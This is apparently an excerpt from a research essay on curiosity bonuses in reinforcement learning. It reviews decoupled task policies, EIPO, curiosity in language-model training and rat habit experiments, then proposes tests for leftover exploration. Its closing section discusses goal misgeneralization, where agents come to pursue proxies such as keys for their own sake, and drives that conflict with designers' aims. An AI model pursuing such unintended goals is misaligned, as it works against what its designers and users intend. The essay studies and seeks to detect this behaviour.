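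Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row of a square grid at each step and has to go right every time to reach a reward of 1 in the far corner, so exploring and earning the reward favour similar behaviour. In Hallway, the agent walks right to a goal and earns further reward by staying there. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, meant to draw the agent away. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes with five random seeds.

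The table gives the task return averaged over 100 evaluations spread across training, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final policy. All the agents use A2C, an actor-critic method, and the curious ones receive a count-based bonus. The first number for Hallway is the distance to the goal, and the second is the number of cells beyond it.

| Task | Never-curious | Single curious policy | Separate task policy |
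| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, 10 and 10 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hallway, 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, 30 and 0 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, 30 and 30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

The separate policy did better than the single curious one in the longer hallways, but worse in these two DeepSea tasks. In the longest hallway with cells beyond the goal, it still scored below the never-curious agent. So removing novelty from a policy's reward did not ensure that the policy would match an agent trained without curiosity.

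Many agents in Hallway, including some with a separate task policy, learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth between it and the next cell. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the agents rarely discover that staying still is worthwhile, because it is penalised by 0.01 per step and rewarded only after ten steps. This explanation is simpler than leftover curiosity, which could look the same.

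#### The distribution-shift problem

The task policy learns from situations that another policy reached, which may be very different from those it would reach by itself, a mismatch called distribution shift. Decoupled A2C corrects for this by multiplying each update by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the weight is 90, and if they are reversed, it is about 0.01. A few samples can then dominate training while others have almost no effect.

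In the 14-row DeepSea task, Schäfer and colleagues found unstable importance weights that appeared to coincide with some of the drops in the task policy's return. Clipping the weights with Retrace gave similar results. When they trained the exploration policy on novelty alone, the two policies diverged further. The task policy still learned to solve a 10-row DeepSea grid, but it appeared to do worse in the harder Hallway task.

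Their remedy was to add a penalty for differences between the two policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It kept the policies close and made returns less variable. However, a penalty on the task policy can bring the curious behaviour back. In the two-action example, let k be the strength of the penalty. The task policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a logit difference of

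d_task = d_curious + (r₁ − r₂)/k

If the task reward is the same with or without the detour, the task policy copies the curious policy exactly and takes the detour with p = 0.9. If the detour lowers the task reward by 1 point, p is 0.77 with k = 1 but 0.0004 with k = 0.1. The designer can avoid this copying by applying the penalty only to the exploration policy, which pulls it towards the task policy. Schäfer and colleagues tried the penalty in each direction and in both at once.

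Penalising only the exploration policy may reduce exploration. Chen and colleagues adapted this form of the method to RND, and their agent scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,500 with a constant bonus. Early in training, the task policy has learned nothing useful about that game, so keeping the exploration policy close to it may have prevented the exploration the bonus was meant to encourage. But on *Star Gunner*, the adapted agent scored 42,300, compared with 16,885 with a constant bonus and 21,036 with no bonus.

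### Alternating between policies under a constraint

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the importance of curiosity during training. It has a mixed policy, trained on both rewards, and a task policy. The mixed policy should maximise the combined reward, subject to earning as much task reward as the best possible task policy. That best policy is unknown, so EIPO uses the current task policy in its place. It enforces the constraint with a multiplier m, which changes the mixed policy's reward to

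(1 + m) r_e + r_i

Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the agent uses the resulting data to improve the task policy.
2. When the objective stops improving, the task policy plays, and the agent uses that data to improve the mixed policy.

At the end of the second stage, the agent estimates whether the mixed policy or the task policy earns more task reward. It raises m if the task policy earns more, and lowers m if the mixed policy does. Chen and colleagues also tried switching stages at every iteration, but this hurt performance, perhaps because neither policy had enough time to train.

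A small test world had a lasting reward at the top of the map and distracting novelty along the bottom. The multiplier m fell for about the first 500,000 steps, which gave curiosity more weight, then rose again once the agent had found the task reward. Across the Atari games, m usually rose during training, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, m fell late in training as the score jumped; a fixed decay schedule would instead have reduced curiosity at that point.

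Chen and colleagues compared methods by the probability that a run of one would outscore a run of the other on the same game, averaged over all 61 games. EIPO's probability of outscoring the never-curious agent was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the original RND agent. Its probability of outscoring the decaying bonus was 0.59. On *Elevator Action*, where decay recovered little, EIPO scored 48,303, slightly above the never-curious agent. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 2,485, nearly matching the constant bonus.

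EIPO reduces the influence of curiosity on the mixed policy but does not end it. The multiplier starts at 0.5, which gives the intrinsic reward two thirds of the weight of the task reward. At a multiplier of 9 this falls to a tenth, and no finite multiplier brings it to zero. Chen and colleagues report that EIPO did poorly on *Enduro* with a different novelty reward, based on errors in predicting the next state, and they attribute this to its "inability to completely turn off the effects of intrinsic rewards".

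A tester who wants curiosity off would therefore run the task policy, but novelty can reach that policy too. While the mixed policy plays, the agent scores each action for the task policy by

m r_e + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where V estimates both rewards under the mixed policy. Over a whole episode, the V terms cancel except for the starting value, so they do not change which policy is best. But the update applies the score to individual actions in states that the mixed policy visited. An action can therefore gain credit for leading to a state with a high novelty value.

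The policies also share their lower layers, which saves memory but means that training one can interfere with the other. To limit this interference, the agent continues to train each policy on its own objective while improving the other. The published results are game scores, so they do not show whether EIPO's task policy explores more than an agent trained without a curiosity reward would.

### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

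Researchers have recently added similar bonuses when training language models with reinforcement learning, where the model usually earns the task reward for a correct final answer. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) uses an RND-style bonus for each complete response, because a bonus for each token (a word or part of a word) severely reduced performance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise its token-level novelty score by producing incoherent text.

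Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, come closest to testing what happens after the bonus ends. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems and gave it a bonus for responses it had assigned a low probability. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. They used GRPO, which has no critic, so there is no value head to delete and the bonus acts directly on the language model's weights.

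Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the bonus, including a "staircase" that keeps it strong at first, then removes it abruptly while training continues. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 50.6 percent with the staircase and 48.2 percent with either a constant bonus or none. Linear and cosine decay fell in between, at 48.7 and 49.7 percent. The results table gives no spread across training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

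They tracked the entropy of the model's word choices throughout training, including after the bonus ended, and found it more stable with the staircase than with a constant bonus. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones, a difference that disappeared in ordinary training. If that run used the staircase, as their best model did, this effect outlasted the bonus. But neither measure shows whether the model still preferred unfamiliar lines of reasoning. Testing that would require comparing its responses after the bonus ended with those of a model that never received one.

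*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) instead uses a separate student model, much as Decoupled RL uses a separate task policy. The student outperformed the base model even with very large weights on the novelty bonus, so it still learned the task. Even with a higher score, though, it could still have some leftover exploratory behaviour.

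## Telling habit from useful search and from an acquired goal

NGU explored 46 rooms per episode on *Pitfall!*. If arm 0 was playing, this may be leftover curiosity, but an agent trained for the score alone would also have to travel widely, because the first reward lies many rooms away. Badia and colleagues credit the exploration to a "directed exploration policy", which could also mean that a curious arm was playing.

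Exploration that remains after the curiosity reward is switched off has three possible explanations. Searching may earn task reward. The agent may be repeating a routine that some reward once trained. Or it may have come to pursue novelty for its own sake, so that it finds ways to new places even when reaching them earns neither reward. Interference between arms, covered earlier, can look like any of these.

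Two changes to the agent's world help to distinguish a habit, a useful search and an acquired goal. After the first, searching can no longer raise the score, and after the second, the agent's usual actions no longer lead anywhere new. A habit should persist after either change, while a useful search should stop. An agent that has acquired novelty as a goal should keep searching after the first change but give up its usual actions after the second. Psychologists make much the same changes in experiments with rats. According to Drummond and Niv (2024), Edward Tolman's theory predicts that behaviour should respond both to the value of an outcome and to whether the action still produces it.

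### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists define habit by an experiment called outcome devaluation. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet.
2. The experimenter lowers the value of the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness.
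3. The rats return to the lever, which now delivers no food.

Withholding the food during the test stops the rats from learning anything new about its value. If they press less, their pressing must depend on what they expect from it, and psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed. If they press as much as before, the behaviour is a habit.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats' lever pressing was goal-directed. The rats earned one food by pressing and received another whatever they did. Illness then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group an aversion to the other food. The first group pressed less than the control group. A general effect of illness could not explain the difference, because the aversions were similarly strong in both groups.

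Later experiments with more training did produce habits. Daw and colleagues report that lever pressing responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. However, rats that learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that many studies failed to produce habits through long training.

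Insensitivity can also come from too little training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the group trained for 8 days was sensitive to devaluation. An agent with little practice might likewise ignore a change for reasons unrelated to habit.

Daw and colleagues attribute the two kinds of behaviour to two ways of valuing an action. In what they call caching, the animal stores a single number for the action's long-run worth. The number doesn't record which food it stands for, so it stays the same when that food loses its value. In what they call tree search, the animal works out the action's consequences step by step from a model of the task, so a food's new value affects the choice at once.

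### Where switching off curiosity resembles devaluation

NGU, Agent57 and the RND agent have no model of the game to search, so all their values are cached. In NGU, the cached value for arm 31 combines score and novelty. Agent57 has separate value heads for score and novelty, so it retains some information that caching normally discards about which reward an action leads to.

Head removal is therefore the closest match to devaluation, because the arm and its weights stay the same, one outcome drops to zero value, and the agent learns nothing new. The result also resembles a pattern in rats. In the earlier example with states A and B, the agent chose the goal from B but turned away from it in A, one step further back. After extensive training, rats still enter the food magazine less often when the food has lost its value, but they keep pressing the lever, which is one step further from the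 food.

The causes differ despite the likeness. Daw and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between caching and tree search, in which the more certain of the two controls each action, though they consider the evidence on magazine entry less persuasive. Agent57 has no tree search, and its error comes from the policy that its extrinsic values describe.

Devaluation keeps the learned policy and changes what an outcome is worth. The arm switch instead brings in another policy, for which novelty was never worth anything, so it is more like testing a second rat that never worked for the devalued food. The novelty reward cannot have directly trained a habit of exploring in arm 0, but the task reward could have. Arm 0 may have learned to search because searching found points, and it may keep searching where none are left.

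Exploring less as arm 0 does not show that a network has responded to devaluation, even if the arm number is treated as a signal of what novelty is worth. The network learned a separate response to each arm number during training, so the response need not come from any change in value. NGU also codes the arm as a list with a single 1 in it, so a tester cannot enter a new weight to see whether the network adjusts sensibly.

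An RND actor with frozen weights automatically fails the devaluation test because its choices depend only on recent screens. It would keep collecting keys in *Montezuma's Revenge* even if keys stopped scoring. By this standard, everything it does is a habit, including the play that earns points. A fair test has to let the agent detect the change. In the experiments described in *Investigating habits*, a review of habit research, rats experience the devalued food before they return to the task. An agent could get the same information from an on-screen signal if it had learned the signal's meaning elsewhere.

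### Curiosity and score often favour the same acts

The version of NGU without any game reward shows how much the two rewards can overlap:

| Game | Human | NGU without game reward | NGU with game reward, arm 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 383.0 | 532.8 |
| Q*bert | 13.4k | 28.1k | 465.8k |
| Space Invaders | 1.6k | 5.5k | 44.6k |
| Beam Rider | 16.9k | 6.4k | 68.7k |
| Pong | 14.6 | −8.4 | 19.6 |
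| Montezuma's Revenge | 4.8k | 3.4k | 10.4k |
| Pitfall! | 6.5k | 600.4 | 8.4k |
| Private Eye | 69.6k | 7.5k | 100.0k |

Badia and colleagues note that this version beats human performance on average over the five games with frequent rewards, the first five in the table. Much of that average comes from *Breakout*, where it scores more than twelve times as much as humans. It also beats the human score on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*, but falls short on the other five games. Badia and colleagues suggest that surviving and exploring what the agent can control are useful in many games.

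In *Breakout*, keeping the ball in play earns both the curiosity reward and the game reward, so a tester who saw the agent do this after the switch could not tell which reward had trained it to. The three explanations predict different behaviour only where the most novel course of action differs from the best-scoring one, as in the coin room.

Curiosity can also train skills that work in unfamiliar places. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* using only a curiosity reward, which it earned by reaching states whose features it had predicted badly. The agent learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that it learned to deal with enemies because dying would have kept it from new parts of the level.

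They then ran the trained policy on two other levels without further learning, and compared it with agents that continued training or started afresh there. All the training used curiosity alone. The figures are average distances covered:

| Level | First-level policy, unchanged | After 1.5 million more iterations | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31.9 | 466 | 455.5 after 3.5 million iterations |
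| 3 | 319.3 | 97.5 | 42.2 after 5 million iterations |

On the third level, the agent with the unchanged policy went more than seven times as far as an agent that had trained there for 5 million iterations. It therefore kept exploring in a level it had never seen, while no reward was updating its weights. A memorised sequence of button presses is unlikely to have produced this, because the third level has different structures and enemies.

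But transfer alone does not establish that the agent pursues novelty. The policy maps screens to actions, so a flexible routine can take the agent far in new surroundings if the obstacles look like ones it has practised on. The failure on the second level fits this account. That level is set at night, and Pathak and colleagues think the policy failed because the level looked different, a problem that further training corrected.

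The same experiment suggests that exploration does not always last. On the third level, further training on curiosity cut the distance from 319.3 to 97.5. The agent could not get past a certain point and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no curiosity reward. Pathak and colleagues report that updates on these tiny rewards slowly degraded the policy. In the earlier two-action example, a preference survived indefinitely because the gradient was exactly zero. Real updates are noisy, so unrewarded behaviour may also wear away.

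Curious behaviour can even disappear while the curiosity reward is still on. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid for 100,000 episodes each, rewarding them only for transitions that a separate network predicted badly. As that network improved, familiar transitions earned less reward and the robots' behaviour changed. The arm first pushed two cubes around. By about 25,000 episodes it could pick one up reliably, by 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of its workspace, and at around 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners. The humanoid learned to walk, then switched to sitting and exercises on the ground, and later went back to walking.

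These behaviours were useful, although training kept replacing them. Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and gave five old copies, as fixed skills, to a new agent learning to lift the red cube. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as hand-designed auxiliary rewards. Groth and colleagues also remark that a task policy trained after curiosity "might also be biased towards exploration as a side-effect", but they did not test this.

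Copies of the agent saved during training would help a tester identify a routine. If the remaining exploration closely matches what the agent did at one stage of training with the curiosity reward, but not before or after, a surviving routine is the more likely explanation. The stages may be harder to tell apart in NGU, because a large part of its novelty reward stays much the same throughout training.

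### Chasing a bonus without exploring

An agent can pursue novelty without travelling widely or learning much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with the display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. The display responds to button presses with varied digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows.

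Inspecting is the better way to explore. The agent that inspects can still hear the alarm, and it could simulate the display because it knows the rule. The agent that plays can never recover the startup answer by waiting, because any finite silence is consistent with both a later alarm and no alarm, so in the worst case it can only guess.

Several familiar bonuses nevertheless favour play over inspection. With the paper's count-based bonus, every policy that earns the maximum skips inspection if the reward is summed over 64 or more steps. Every such policy also skips inspection under two rewards for hard-to-predict observations, at any discount factor below 1, and under a reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it sees. Inspection leaves the agent with a blank display, so an agent that inspects learns one useful fact but loses a long run of small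 bonuses.

Rewards for information gain do better. They favour inspection at every discount factor below 1, because the display gives no information about which kind of machine the agent has. But two other rewards for changes in belief fail in a second example, where the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or only three, one at a time. The three small changes in belief earn more total reward than the single large one, so the agent leaves the fourth bit unknown.

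Viteri and colleagues analyse policies that maximise each reward exactly. Trained agents may fall short of the maximum, and the analysis does not cover NGU's own bonus. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent by the number of rooms it visits. An agent that had acquired novelty as a goal might stay in front of a changing display, and one that toured the building might be looking for a key. A useful test, based on the alarm machine, would be to make the agent choose between variety and information.

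### Measuring search in a purpose-built world

A tester has little control over where searching is useful in Atari games, and would do better to build a small world. Suppose a building has a hall and four rooms, and a coin in one room gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With no clue to the coin's position, an agent that never searches the same room twice enters 2.5 rooms on average. If a sign in the hall shows the right room, the agent needs to enter only that one.

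The tester should record at least three measures besides score: the number of rooms the agent enters, the share of all positions it visits, and its detours, meaning the steps it takes beyond the shortest route to a coin whose position it knows. The empty 15 × 15 coin room from the previous sections shows why the score is not enough. An agent that walks straight to the coin needs 10 steps on average. One that sweeps the room square by square, collecting the coin only when it happens to cross it, would average about 111 steps under the 200-step limit. It would still collect the coin in 89 percent of episodes, so its score would be only a ninth lower.

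Two baselines are necessary. The first, an agent that was never curious, shows how much searching the task alone produces, but it may be a weaker player and search less because it never found the distant rewards. The second is the task policy described earlier, which uses a separate network without the novelty input and learns from curious episodes. If it searches as much as arm 0, knowledge of where rewards lie is enough to explain the searching. Both baselines should start from the same positions as arm 0, and every agent needs several training runs.

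### Making novelty worthless, then costly

To copy the devaluation procedure, the tester would teach the agents about signs in a separate building and let them practise searching in the main building without any signs. The tester would then freeze the weights and put signs in the main building for the first time. An agent that searches because searching finds the coin should go straight to the room the sign indicates. An agent following a trained routine would ignore the sign and continue to enter about 2.5 rooms per episode. An agent that pursues novelty might enter the other three rooms first and take the coin last, because the coin ends the episode.

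If the baselines also ignore the sign, the agents have not carried its meaning over to the main building, and the test is not evidence for or against habit. NGU and Agent57 also receive the latest task reward as an input and keep a memory within each episode, so they can adjust to recent rewards even with frozen weights. The test should therefore give no reward before the coin.

The tester can then put the agent in front of two doors. One leads to a room full of changing patterns that carry no information, and the other leads to a plain room with a sign that shows where the coin is. An agent that searches to raise its score should choose the room with the sign, and one that pursues novelty should choose the room with the patterns. An agent acting from habit should choose whichever door looks more like the ones it used in training.

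Penalizing novelty goes further than removing its reward. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which models the rat experiments, represents poisoning as a change in the food's reward from 1 to −1, rather than to 0. The tester could subtract 0.2 points for each unnecessary room the agent enters while the sign is showing, and continue training so that the agent can learn about the penalty.

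A drop in exploration at this stage would not rule out a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports on rats that kept pressing a lever in a test without food, even though the food now made them ill. When the lever delivered the food again, the untreated rats pressed less, which the paper attributes to direct punishment of the habit. Rats that had received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, pressed about as often as rats whose food had kept its value.

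A better sign of an acquired goal would be a change of method. Suppose the tester deducts points when the agent uses any of three doors, but leaves open a longer passage to the same rooms that carries no penalty. An agent following a habit should use the three doors less and ignore the passage. An agent that pursues novelty should start using the passage, even though nothing in the rooms raises its score.

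### Changing what the actions do

The tester can also change which actions lead to new places. For example, a corridor that used to lead to an unexplored room could now lead back to the hall. An agent following a habit would keep going round the loop, whereas one pursuing novelty should soon try something else. This test works only if the agent can recognise the hall as familiar, either from memory or from the novelty signal it still receives. Running the test with the real signal and then with a false one would show which the agent used.

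In another version, the tester swaps the buttons for left and right. The agent should first practise both layouts by walking to a visible coin, but earn novelty rewards under only one. If its exploration stops under the other layout, the agent had probably learned to press certain buttons on certain screens. If exploration carries over, it depends less on particular button presses, but it could still come from a routine based on places, such as always taking the nearest door.

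The last step is to train a copy of the agent on the task reward alone. Useful search should survive this training because it still raises the score. A routine should fade only where it lowers the score, but an acquired goal might do the same. This step is more useful for detecting interference. If arm 0's detours disappear and its score rises once the curious arms stop training, the detours probably came from the shared network.

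The table gives the predictions for each test, including those for interference:

| Test | Searching pays | Trained routine | Novelty as a goal | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline trained on the same data | Searches as much as arm 0 | Searches less than arm 0 | Searches less than arm 0 | Plays better than arm 0 |
| A sign shows the coin's room | Goes straight there | Searches as before | Enters the other rooms first | Makes errors with or without the sign |
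| Patterns or information | Chooses information | Chooses the more familiar-looking door | Chooses patterns | Shows no stable preference |
| Charge for unnecessary rooms | Has no detours to give up | Weakens at the charged doors | Switches to the free passage | Changes erratically |
| Corridor loops back to the hall | Tries another way | Repeats the loop | Tries another way | Shows no clear pattern |
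| Swapped buttons | Still searches | Stops, if tied to buttons | Still explores | Plays badly under both layouts |
| Task reward only | Continues | Fades where it costs points | Fades where it costs points | Scores more as detours fall |

No single row is decisive. The sign separates useful search from the other explanations, but a routine and an acquired goal can both send the agent into unnecessary rooms. The free passage and the looped corridor best separate those two. The predictions for interference assume that arm 0's values are only noisy. If arm 0 has instead taken on a curious arm's values, it may behave like an agent with novelty as a goal, and only giving arm 0 its own network would distinguish the two cases.

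### The claim that means become ends

These tests bear on the claim that a trained agent can come to pursue for its own sake something that mattered during training only because it led to reward. This is a claim in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a trained agent does not automatically seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and what the agent pursues depends on which computations training has strengthened. One of these could be a computation that steers the agent towards unexplored rooms.

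*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a game in which agents earn reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce, so it was worth picking up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept gathering more keys than they could use. They had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means of earning reward.

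Steven Byrnes argues in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that designers may need to build a curiosity drive into an AI system to make it capable, and that the drive could then conflict with what they want from the system. If so, a reliable way to turn the drive off would be valuable, and testing for any remaining effects of the drive would show whether it had worked.

An agent that gathers useless keys may have a goal, or it may have learned to move towards anything that looks like a key. The second explanation is simpler and fits the key experiment equally well. Agents of this kind also learn from a narrow range of situations, so the failure may show only that training never required them to distinguish keys from reward, and more varied training could remove it.

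How well Turner's argument applies also depends on the agent's design. It fits the RND agent easily, because training strengthens actions in the actor, which does not use an estimate of reward to choose them. NGU and Agent57 choose the action with the highest estimated reward, so a goal other than reward would have to take the form of an error in those estimates. For instance, arm 0 might overvalue any unfamiliar door because such doors led to points in training. Whether to call this a goal or a cached value that generalises too widely is partly a question of terminology, but the practical difference is whether the agent finds new ways to reach unfamiliar places when the old ones stop working.

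The designer uses novelty as a means to a higher score, but for arm 31 it was part of the reward from the beginning. If arm 31 kept exploring after head removal, an end it was trained on would have outlasted its reward, but no means would have become an end. Arm 0 is a better test of whether a means can become an end, because novelty could only ever help it towards task reward. A never-curious agent that learned to search because searching increased its task reward would also be a better test.

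Arm 0 would strongly support the claim if it kept seeking new places after searching no longer earned reward, passed up information for variety, and took the passage without a penalty once the doors began to deduct points. It would also have to do this more than the baseline trained on the same data. If that baseline did the same, the result would still support the claim, but curiosity during training would not be the cause. The main leftover effect in the published results, a score below the never-curious baseline, is only weak evidence for the claim because interference can explain it.

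A negative result would not rule out that Arm 0's values favour new places. Arm 0 cannot search a model of the building for a route it has never practised, so it might fail to find the free passage either way. An agent that plans could find that passage in its first episode, so the result might not apply to such agents.
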